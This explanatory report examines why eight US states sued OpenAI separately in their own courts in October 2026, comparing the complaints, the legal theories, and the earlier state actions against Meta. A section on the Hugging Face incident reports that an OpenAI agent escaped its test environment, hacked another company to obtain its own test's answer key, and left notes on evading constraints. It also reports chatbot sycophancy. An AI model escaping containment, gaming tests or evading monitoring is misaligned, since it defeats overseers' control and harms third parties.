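# Why eight US states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts in October 2026

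## What happened on October 14, 2026, and how states sue companies

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The states were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed a separate lawsuit in a court of its own state, accusing OpenAI of breaking that state's consumer-protection law by assuring the public that ChatGPT was safe while it was harming people, especially children. The states had prepared the suits together. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints, the documents that open the lawsuits, share large identical passages and the same counsel.

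Brenna Bird of Iowa, Kris Kobach of Kansas, Mike Hilgers of Nebraska and JB McCuskey of West Virginia made the announcement together at a news conference at the Iowa Capitol (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Bird quoted a recent remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. She replied that attorneys general "refuse to accept that." Kobach said that attorneys general often coordinate their litigation but seldom gather to announce it, and that he had driven three and a half hours to be there. Kris Mayes of Arizona made a separate announcement in Phoenix, and its title summarizes the legal theory: *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

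The eight courts, as Bernard and Hendrix list them, are these:

| State | Court | County seat | State capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Maricopa County Superior Court | Phoenix | Phoenix |
| Arkansas | Faulkner County Circuit Court | Conway | Little Rock |
| Idaho | Ada County District Court | Boise | Boise |
| Iowa | Polk County District Court | Des Moines | Des Moines |
| Kansas | Shawnee County District Court | Topeka | Topeka |
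| Montana | Lewis and Clark County District Court | Helena | Helena |
| Nebraska | Buffalo County District Court | Kearney | Lincoln |
| West Virginia | Mason County Circuit Court | Point Pleasant | Charleston |

Superior court, circuit court and district court are different names for a state's ordinary trial court. The five "district courts" in the table are state courts, not US District Courts, which are federal. Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia filed away from their capitals. A state has some choice of county when it sues over a product that people use everywhere. Florida sued OpenAI in Highlands County in June, saying that its claims arose there and that the county had thousands of ChatGPT users.

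### Who sues, and for whom

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who defends the state in court, advises its agencies and brings cases in its name. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including all eight that sued OpenAI, so the person who decides to sue a company usually answers to voters rather than the governor.

Other lawsuits filed the same week show how a state's case differs from a private one. On October 14, lawyers filed four suits in San Francisco for individuals allegedly harmed by OpenAI's products. In such a suit, the plaintiff must prove their own injury, and the money at stake is mainly compensation for it. A day earlier, a mother and her two children had filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. In a class action, a few named people sue for everyone in the same position. A judge must first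 agree that the claims are similar enough to settle in one case. Companies fight hard at that stage because, if the judge refuses, the case covers only the named plaintiffs.

An attorney general skips that stage because the state itself is the plaintiff, and the statute gives it the right to act for the public. Bird said at the Capitol that Iowa law lets her step in "on behalf of the whole group of Iowans" whom a company has hurt. She gave this as the reason for going state by state, saying that her power comes from Iowa's own statute, so she takes the case to an Iowa court. That explains why Iowa sues under Iowa law, but it doesn't fully explain why the eight states sued separately, since states have in the past pleaded their separate statutes together in a single case.

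### What the law forbids and what a court can order

Every state has a consumer-protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A deceptive practice is a statement or omission likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. An unfair practice is typically conduct that does serious harm consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and it need not involve a false statement. The states word these tests differently, but legislatures generally wrote them broadly so that a new kind of product would not need a new law. The privacy group EPIC made this point about chatbots in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*: "No law has an AI exemption."

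Parents who sue over a child's death must show that ChatGPT helped cause it, but a state that alleges deception under the statute must show that OpenAI described its product misleadingly. The state uses deaths and injuries largely as evidence that the description was false. This lightens its burden on causation, the hardest question, but ties its case closely to what OpenAI told the public and when.

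If the state wins, the main things it can ask for are money penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Scripps News reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) that the eight states want both.

A civil penalty is money a company pays to the state for breaking the law, and it does not depend on anyone's loss. Statutes usually set it per violation, so the total depends heavily on what a court counts as one violation, such as an advertisement or each customer it misled. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and it told the court that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If the court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. Judges have discretion and often award far less, but a company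 weighing a settlement has to consider the maximum.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can grant one at the end of a case, or temporarily near the beginning if waiting would cause harm. Florida has asked for an unusually strong one. On September 28, the state requested a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had further safety measures in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). OpenAI could hardly stop developing a model in Florida alone, so such an order from one county court would affect the company everywhere it does business.

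Removal is a defendant's transfer of a case from state court to federal court. Remand is the federal court's order sending the case back to state court. A contingency fee is a lawyer's fee that the client owes only if the case brings in money, and it is usually a share of that money. The term matters here because states often hire private law firms for suits of this size.

### The accusation and OpenAI's reply

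The eight complaints differ in their details, but according to Bernard and Hendrix they share a core claim that OpenAI vouched for the safety of a harmful product. The states describe a chatbot that assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and fed users' paranoia and delusions. They object to the models' sycophancy, or habit of agreeing with users and flattering them, and to their imitation of human feeling, which the states regard as ways to make people dependent. They accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety, for instance by promising its safety researchers a larger share of computing power and not delivering it. A second charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent or serious age checks. The states also raise the behaviour of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, citing a July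 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Iowa devotes a separate count to that kind of testing.

OpenAI answered the same day with a statement that the technology newsletter *Platformer* printed most fully, in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company claimed "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack, conceded that "no system can be perfect", and pointed to its parental controls, its break reminders and the protections in its models for younger users. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with tighter limits. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, also reported OpenAI's figures that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or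 productivity, and that teenagers spend on average under 15 minutes a day on it.

Those numbers may well be right without refuting the accusation. The complaints focus on vulnerable users who talked to the chatbot at length, and a small number of such users would barely change an average across all teenagers.

OpenAI's statement ended by saying that the company wished to work with the states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." A lawsuit cannot set such rules, because a judgment binds only the parties to the case, and a rival with weaker safeguards can carry on as before. Kobach had already argued at the Iowa Capitol that it would be "foolish" to wait for a national standard while people came to harm. He said Congress had held hearings for more than a year and received over 150 bills, most of which still had no committee vote. Neither side disputes that a general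 rule would reach more companies, but they disagree about what a state should do until one exists.

### From Florida's suit to December 2026

Florida had sued first. On June 1, 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced what he called the "first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit" against OpenAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten counts and is more than 80 pages long. It names as defendants five OpenAI companies and CEO Sam Altman, whom Florida wants the court to hold personally liable.

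Florida's complaint already contained much of what the eight states later alleged: the safety advertising aimed at families, the suicides, the mass shooters who allegedly had help from the chatbot, and the collection of minors' data. Florida also contrasted OpenAI's advertising, including a campaign that showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, with an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in around 45 per cent of answers about world events. Florida sued under the consumer-protection statute and under older, judge-made law, including negligence and public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community at large. It stated that it was making no claims under federal law.

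Within two weeks of Florida's filing, a coalition of attorneys general had opened an investigation of OpenAI and asked it for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI said that it was cooperating. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. On August 3, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about the incident and accused OpenAI of "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. Every October plaintiff except Arizona and West Virginia signed that letter, so six of the eight had taken a joint position on OpenAI ten weeks before they sued. Later in August, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled child-safety claims by nearly every state.

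By mid-July, Florida's case was in federal court in Fort Pierce, and the state was trying to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). By mid-September, a federal judge had sent it back (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). So when the eight states filed a month later, the nearest precedent favoured a state that wanted to stay in its own courts.

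More states followed, each suing separately in its own courts. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23 under its consumer-protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California filed a different kind of case, centered on the Hugging Face attack, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Echoing the company's response in October, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Oregon sued a day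 after California, in Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland, over harm to children and misleading assurances to parents. *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026) describes it as a $2.035 billion action.

Including Florida and the eight, at least twelve states had sued OpenAI by early December 2026. Some counts are mistakenly higher. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), a useful collection of the complaints on a blog that tracks AI litigation, lists Pennsylvania alongside Florida as having sued OpenAI before October. But the linked document's file name refers to a "character.ai complaint" accepted on May 1, 2026, and Character.AI is a different chatbot company. A Pennsylvania suit against OpenAI in May would also contradict Uthmeier's claim to be first. Outside the United States,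 the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September.

The eight October cases were less than eight weeks old at that point and had produced no widely reported hearing or ruling.

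## The eight complaints compared

Bernard and Hendrix reported that the eight complaints contain identical passages and that the states share counsel. They judge the coordination to be closer to filing one document eight times than to merely agreeing on a filing date. Until a court rules, the wording of the complaints is the best evidence of how closely the states worked together. Most of it supports Bernard and Hendrix, though the legal claims vary more than the shared text would suggest.

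### The shared text

The common drafting is easiest to see in the press releases. Mayes announced her suit separately, but her office's title follows a formula and includes the phrase "for Deceiving Arizonans about the Safety of ChatGPT" (Arizona Attorney General's Office). *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (KVSH, 2026) shows that Nebraska used the same title with "Nebraskans" in place of "Arizonans". Judging from the releases linked in Carolino's *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026), West Virginia's title also fits the pattern, and Iowa's differs only by adding parents. Tim Griffin of Arkansas wrote his own headline, about "misleading Arkansans".

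The complaints resemble each other in wording as well as in title. Nebraska accused OpenAI of "misleading the public into believing" that ChatGPT is a safe tool. *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws* (Schulz, 2026) reports West Virginia's accusation in the same words. The headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct", and Carolino's summary of what four of the states want uses nearly the same adjectives.

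Press releases are weaker evidence of coordination than complaints, since an office could borrow a headline and still draft its own lawsuit. But accounts of the lawsuits also suggest coordination. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes one set of allegations to the suits as a group, including the estimate that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. Eight offices would be much less likely to settle independently on the same market estimate than on a general accusation, such as that a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

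There is less public evidence about the common counsel. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Blankinship, wrote a letter recommending a private firm for the OpenAI investigation and any lawsuit that followed, but the letter concerns only Iowa.

Because the complaints share drafting, a passage that news coverage quotes from one state's complaint may also appear in the others. Idaho told its court that OpenAI's revenues had come at the cost of "lost loved ones, disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". This could be the Idaho attorney general's own view, but it could just as well come from the shared draft, in which case the other states told their courts the same thing. Readers can safely treat a quotation from one complaint as that state's own position only when it depends on that state's law.

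### What the states allege in common, and their evidence

The complaints share the core claim that OpenAI vouched for the safety of a harmful product, along with many details. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also attack the broader promise that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable", citing poor tax advice and damage to users' critical thinking. They say OpenAI created a false impression of safety partly through its origin as a non-profit, a status it has largely abandoned, and through the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that it claimed for its app. The states add that some of the chatbot's guardrails are easy to get around, and that the company hurried from one model to the next without enough testing.

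The states draw on what Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called a "shared set of known evidence", such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT told particular users, and whistleblowers' accounts can show that OpenAI knew of a danger while it was advertising safety. That knowledge matters because the states have less reason to seek heavy penalties against a company that honestly believed its own advertising.

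The third kind of material comes from other people's lawsuits. Iowa's petition (the state's term for a complaint) cites a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide. It also cites parents who say that the chatbot told their teenage son he could safely take a combination of drugs, which killed him (Opsahl). No court has yet upheld these allegations, and repeating them in a second lawsuit doesn't make them any better established. If the parents' cases fail on the facts, Iowa will need other proof of the same events.

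Zweifel-Keegan thought the evidence was limited for now but ample for "creative allegations". The states expect to get more evidence in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must give the other relevant documents. In a letter of August 3, six of the eight had already indicated what they would look for by telling OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including internal reviews, employees' recommendations for more safeguards and the names of staff who knew about the July incident.

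The age of the evidence is a problem for all eight complaints. The Associated Press noted that every allegation may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens with stronger protections around subjects like suicide and sexual chats. The states replied that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, gave this view some support the week before, when it reported that some of the new protections don't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

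How much this matters depends on what a state asks for. A civil penalty punishes what OpenAI has already done, so later improvements are no defence, though they may persuade a judge to reduce the sum. If a state seeks an injunction, which governs future conduct, OpenAI can argue that a court has no reason to order changes it has already made. The states would then have to prove that the present ChatGPT is dangerous, with more recent evidence than they have pleaded so far.

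### The Hugging Face incident and the claims about AI agents

The allegations about AI agents come mainly from one event in July 2026, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts described in an August letter based on public reporting. According to the letter, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of an agent that ran on two of its most advanced models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally keep its models from dangerous hacking, and it relied on an isolated test environment with no route to the internet.

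The agent exploited a software flaw to escape its isolation, reached the internet and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face to get the answer key to its own test. It took more than 17,000 hostile actions, seized a machine at another company to use as a base, and found four logins that gave it access to four other services. OpenAI did not know that its agent had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

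This is a serious safety failure, but it fits awkwardly into a consumer-protection case. These laws protect people who buy and use products, and the direct victim here was a company that was not OpenAI's customer in this matter. The states get around this problem in different ways.

Arizona treats the incident as deception, alleging that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking from consumers. The August letter makes concealment harder to prove for the July incident, because OpenAI could not have hidden the hacking before noticing it, and it disclosed the event on July 21. Arizona's charge is therefore likely to depend on earlier warning signs. The letter mentions that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

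Iowa made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count, meaning a legal claim that can succeed or fail independently of the others. This is a sensible precaution because the theory is novel. If the judge decides that consumer law doesn't cover laboratory tests, Iowa could still win its case about children.

The incident also shaped what the states want courts to do. In August the 15 attorneys general, including Griffin, demanded that OpenAI stop tests that prompt its models to carry out complex attacks "unless and until" it could show that it controlled them. In October Griffin asked an Arkansas court for a broader halt. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models altogether until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The August demand had left OpenAI to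 make its own case for resuming tests.

OpenAI says the July incident was exceptional. In October it said it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to that incident.

### Where the complaints differ

The table below is based on the officials' announcements and published accounts of the suits. "Core claim" means the allegation that OpenAI deceived the public about safety, especially children's safety. "Common requests" means civil penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the states want data deleted and are seeking orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specific conditions.

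| State | Laws used | Distinctive claims | Orders and payments requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Consumer-fraud law | Core claim, extended to unlicensed professional advice and concealed hacking incidents | Common requests |
| Arkansas | Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act; judge-made law | Negligence, public nuisance, defective design, misuse of minors' data | Common requests; refunds and damages; a halt to testing the most advanced models until outside monitors approve; a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI shows they will follow human values |
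| Idaho | Consumer-protection law | Core claim | Common requests |
| Iowa | Consumer Fraud Act | Separate count on testing agents; harm to older residents | Common requests, with higher penalties where older people were harmed |
| Kansas | Consumer Protection Act | Core claim | Common requests |
| Montana | Consumer-protection law; Consumer Data Privacy Act | Collection of minors' data and precise location without consent; manipulative design | Common requests |
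| Nebraska | Consumer Protection Act; Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | Core claim, plus breach of a law on designing online services for minors | Common requests |
| West Virginia | Consumer-protection laws | Core claim | Common requests |

The complaints may not all name the same defendants. Stan counted eight OpenAI companies in the 73-page Arkansas complaint, while News and Sentinel's *West Virginia joins seven states suing OpenAI over alleged risks to children* (2026) mentions only OpenAI Global LLC. The newspaper may have named only the first company on a longer list.

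Arizona is the best place to start, because it shows how much a state can do with a consumer-protection statute alone. Filips (2026), in *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, described a case about deceptive practices and risks to minors. Arizona distilled its case into a handful of counts, which Zweifel-Keegan summarized as follows:

1. OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its ratings in app stores.
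2. It hid its use of "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users. Arizona's examples are the chatbot's humanlike manner and its flattery, which it says foster dependence.
3. It unfairly sold a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
4. It unfairly offered medical, legal and accounting advice that was unlicensed and often wrong.
5. It failed to secure its test environments and concealed the hacking that followed.

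The words "deceptive" and "unfair" in the statute are broad enough to cover all of this. Under them, Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities the same things. A state can therefore bring almost all of these allegations to court without a special AI law or even a privacy law.

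Other states add more statutes mostly because violations of a specific law can be easier to prove. Montana, for example, revised its Consumer Data Privacy Act to put more weight on protecting minors, according to Privado's *US Privacy Laws*. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the act now forbids a company to use a "system design feature to significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" without consent, which must come from a parent or guardian if the minor is a child.

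Montana has less to prove about flattery than Arizona does, but only because its legislature created a separate legal basis for the claim. Arizona has to persuade a court that OpenAI deceived people by not telling them it had built a flattering chatbot. Montana can argue that flattery is a design feature that keeps minors talking and that nobody consented to, without having to show that anyone was deceived. OpenAI will presumably deny that flattery is a "feature" in this sense, and may say that it didn't know which users were minors.

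Arkansas's children's privacy law works similarly. It covers the collection, use and retention of minors' data, and it prohibits some collection outright. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI gathered personal information for targeted advertising and for purposes unconnected with the service the child was using, and that it kept the data too long. Nebraska has claims under its design code for services that minors use. Three of the eight states thus have claims under a statute that concerns minors or has special rules for them, which helps explain why children are so prominent in suits that are also about tax advice and hacking.

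Arkansas's remaining additions are claims of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and defective design, meaning a design that makes a product unreasonably dangerous. A negligence claim generally requires proof that the carelessness caused an injury, which the state's consumer statute does not, but it gives Arkansas another route to damages.

Zweifel-Keegan gives Arkansas as an example of the states that pleaded negligence and public nuisance, so others among the eight may have done so too. Arkansas's past practice is one likely explanation for its choice. In an unrelated complaint filed in the same county court in December 2023, the State of Arkansas (2023) combined claims under the same Deceptive Trade Practices Act with negligence, public nuisance and unjust enrichment, a claim to recover money that a defendant gained wrongfully. Arkansas may also have followed Florida,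 whose June complaint against OpenAI pleaded negligence and public nuisance. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, that suit calls ChatGPT a defective product. Differences in state law don't explain Arkansas's choice, because both claims exist in some form in nearly every state and other attorneys general could have considered them.

Iowa's law seems to have affected which facts the state emphasized. Although the case was announced as a defence of children, the petition highlights harm to older residents and points out that OpenAI tries to attract them, for instance with events that teach older adults AI skills. Iowa law allows higher penalties when the victims are older, so the state has a financial reason to plead those facts. Arkansas has a comparable provision and has also asked for the extra penalty, for older and disabled people, so the focus on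 older users is less particular to Iowa than the attention to its petition suggests.

Iowa probably included a separate count on testing agents more because of Attorney General Bird's earlier work on the Hugging Face incident than because of the state's statute. Bird led the August letter about it, and her staff had been working on it for more than two months when they sued. Arizona, which did not sign the letter, addressed the same conduct in its deception claim.

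### What a single complaint could have held

Although the counts differ, the identical passages show that the states, or lawyers working for them, wrote a large part of the complaints together. This shared text does not show that the states had to file separately. If anything, it makes separate filing more puzzling, because eight plaintiffs with the same set of facts would save effort by stating it once.

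The states' different statutes don't prevent a joint complaint either. A single complaint can have one count for each state, so that the court applies Montana's privacy act to Montana's users and Nebraska's design code to Nebraska's. Arkansas could have pleaded negligence in counts that the other seven did not join. Only Iowa and Arkansas could have requested the higher penalties for harm to older people. Nearly everything in the table's second and third columns would fit in one complaint, though it would be very long.

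The requested orders would have been harder to combine than the penalties. OpenAI could pay eight separate penalties, but it has one program for developing and testing its models, and a single judge would be unlikely to issue eight different orders about it. The states would have had to agree on what to ask for, or at least tolerate each other's requests.

The eight states may not have been able to agree on a joint complaint. Arkansas wants a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI proves that they will act in line with human values. Hilgers, announcing Nebraska's suit, said that the United States "must win the race for artificial intelligence" and that the leading labs have the tools to stay ahead. McCuskey said in Des Moines that the lawsuits were not meant to impede AI, which he expects to cure cancer and help the military. Neither man has publicly objected to Arkansas's request, and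 their own complaints may contain strong demands. But because the states sued separately, neither had to sign a complaint that included Arkansas's request.

A joint complaint would have put all eight states' claims before one trial judge and, if a jury heard the case, one jury drawn from one place. Hilgers said he sued in Nebraska because he wants "Nebraska parents" on the jury that decides what harm Nebraska suffered. A joint complaint filed in Iowa could have included claims under all three of Nebraska's statutes, but Iowans would have decided whether OpenAI broke them.

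## Ways for states to sue together, and how they fared against Meta

A joint complaint was only one way for the eight states to work together. Attorneys general also investigate companies jointly and settle without suing, or sue in many courts and then negotiate together. Between 2021 and 2026, attorneys general used all of these methods against Meta in a dispute over children's safety that resembles the one with OpenAI. The Meta cases are the best available test of what each method achieves, although they also differed in other ways.

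### Who controls the case, who decides it and whom it binds

| Form | Who controls it | Who decides | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate investigation ending in a settlement | One or a few lead offices, acting for the members | The negotiators, with a judge's approval at the end | The company and each state that signs |
| Joint action in one federal court | A few lead states, acting for all the plaintiffs | One federal judge and often a jury | The company and every state in the case |
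| Parallel suits in state courts | Each attorney general | A different judge, and sometimes a jury, in each state | The company and one state per judgment |
| Mixture | Lead states for the shared part, each attorney general for the rest | Several courts, often followed by one joint settlement | The company and whichever states signed or went to judgment |

A multistate investigation usually starts with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, which state laws generally let an attorney general send before suing. The states save the cost of separate inquiries, and the company answers one set of demands instead of dozens. If the evidence is strong, the two sides negotiate a settlement, which a judge typically enters as a consent judgment, a court order on terms both sides have agreed to. If the company later breaks its promises, a state can go back to the judge. But a company doesn't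 have to settle, so the states' bargaining power depends on the threat of a lawsuit.

In a joint action, the states sue together, and the lead states write most of the briefs and question most of the witnesses. This is efficient, but one adverse ruling on a shared legal question can defeat every state's claims. The states also need a court they will all accept, usually a federal one, since few attorneys general would willingly leave their state's claims to another state's judges. A federal court can hear a case only on certain grounds, such as a claim under a federal law.

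In parallel suits, each attorney general keeps full control of their own case and repeats much of the work the others do. The states can coordinate as closely as these eight did, but their suits remain legally separate. A judge in Boise, for example, will decide only Idaho's claims against OpenAI.

In large disputes, states often act both separately and jointly. In the 1990s, states sued the big cigarette makers one by one, mostly in their own courts. Four states settled separately, and the other 46, some of which had never sued, signed a joint agreement in 1998 worth more than $200 billion.

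### The 42-state investigation of OpenAI

OpenAI was already facing a multistate investigation when the eight states sued. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed the company on June 12, 2026, on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The subpoena covers advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, consumer and health data, minors and older people, and the underlying models and their sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). The October complaints cover most of the same subjects. The main addition is the hacking by AI agents, which the states were unlikely to foresee in June because the Hugging Face incident happened in July.

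The legal newsletter theinnovationattorney, in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, says attorneys general have used multistate investigations for decades. One office coordinates, the members share what they learn, and a single subpoena produces evidence they can all use. The coalition can also pressure a company without going to court. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, pointed out that OpenAI had just filed confidentially to go public. A company going public must tell investors about serious government investigations.

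It is unclear whether any of the eight states belong to this coalition. *State Attorneys General Launch Investigation Into OpenAI* (Mitchell, 2026) reported eight days after the subpoena that the members' names were still undisclosed. Harvey identifies the coalition with the 42 attorneys general who wrote a warning letter to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI in December 2025. If that is right, the letter's signatures would show which of the eight belong. But the matching number is weak evidence that the two groups are the same, because 42 attorneys general also sued Meta in October 2023, and the membership of such groups changes from one matter to the next.

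The coalition is so large that some of the eight October plaintiffs probably belong to it, even if its 42 members include the District of Columbia and US territories, as counts of attorneys general often do. If all 42 are states, only eight states are outside it. At least twelve states had sued OpenAI by early December, so at least four of them would have to be members. The October plaintiffs could all be outsiders only if they were exactly those eight. Florida would then have to be a member, yet theinnovationattorney describes Florida as having moved ahead of the coalition independently.

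Iowa's letter recommending a private firm shows that the state was investigating OpenAI in some form before it sued, but it could have been acting alone.

A state in the coalition is still free to sue, and membership could help by giving it access to documents that OpenAI has handed over. What the eight have made public shows little sign of such documents. They may not have had the coalition's evidence, or they may have had it under a confidentiality agreement. In mid-October, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* still described the New York-led inquiry as under way, so the coalition could still settle, sue jointly or break up into separate cases.

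### How the states divided against Meta

The coalition that investigated Meta broke up. In November 2021, attorneys general announced a nationwide inquiry into Instagram's effects on young people, led by eight states including California, Florida, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Vermont. The inquiry produced no settlement, and 42 attorneys general sued Meta on the same day, October 24, 2023.

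Of these, 33 filed one joint complaint in a federal court in northern California. The other nine "filed lawsuits in their respective states" (Education Week, 2026). Seven states and the District of Columbia went to their local courts, while Florida chose a federal court in Florida. Massachusetts, Tennessee and Vermont sued in their own courts even though they had helped lead the investigation.

Published counts of the states in the joint complaint vary. McCauley (2026) reported in *Maine to receive $56 million in landmark Meta settlement over addictive features* that Maine had sued "along with 33 other" attorneys general, which would make 34 and is probably a slip. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* mentions 29 states that sued in 2023. That appears to be the number still in the case at trial, after several of the original 33 had left.

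The joint complaint against Meta made claims under both federal and state law. According to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states accused Meta of designing features that drove excessive use, misleading families about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The last claim was under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that allows state attorneys general to sue in federal court. This gave the 33 states a common legal basis and a court that could hear all of them. The eight states' known claims against OpenAI are under state law, which makes it easier for them to stay in state court but leaves them without that simple route to a joint federal case.

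Five of the eight states (Arizona, Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia) were plaintiffs in the joint complaint against Meta. Mayes, Kobach and Hilgers were all in office at the time, so for them at least, suing OpenAI separately was a change of method.

The eight states also moved much faster this time, suing OpenAI four months after New York's subpoena. The Meta lawsuits came almost two years after that investigation was announced. If the eight had waited for the coalition, and it had taken as long as it did with Meta, they would have sued in 2028.

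### New Mexico's verdict

New Mexico, which was not one of the 42, was the first state to win a verdict against Meta. It sued alone in a state court in December 2023, about six weeks after the others, and its case centred on the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms. The state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they were not.

On March 24, 2026, a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found that the company had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million. The web address and description of *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* refer to a "consumer protection playbook" that won $942 million from Meta, but that entire sum comes from New Mexico's case.

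A Los Angeles jury ruled against Meta the day after New Mexico's did, but no state was a party to the Los Angeles case. The jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, according to The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). In May, Meta settled the first case by a school district, Breathitt in Kentucky, before trial. Lawyers had watched that case closely because an early result helps both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

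The New Mexico verdict likewise showed the states that a jury would punish Meta heavily under a consumer-protection statute much like their own.

### The joint trial and the settlement

The joint case went to trial on August 18, 2026, in Oakland, California, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a jury. She was also handling a multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge manages many related cases before trial. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey represented the larger group (Michigan Public, 2026), and trials for other states would have followed. A joint action can therefore still split into several trials when the plaintiffs rely on different state laws.

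The two sides announced a settlement on Wednesday, August 26, in the second week of the trial. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to testify the day before, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to appear before the jury. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, told reporters, "They know it's going poorly", according to MLex (2026). Meta said that it had "partnered with state attorneys general to set a new industry standard". Each side had reason to describe the outcome as it did. The timing gives Tong's account some support, since Meta had lost before two juries in March and settled before its most prominent witness appeared. But companies also settle during trials they might win, because a loss would be so expensive.

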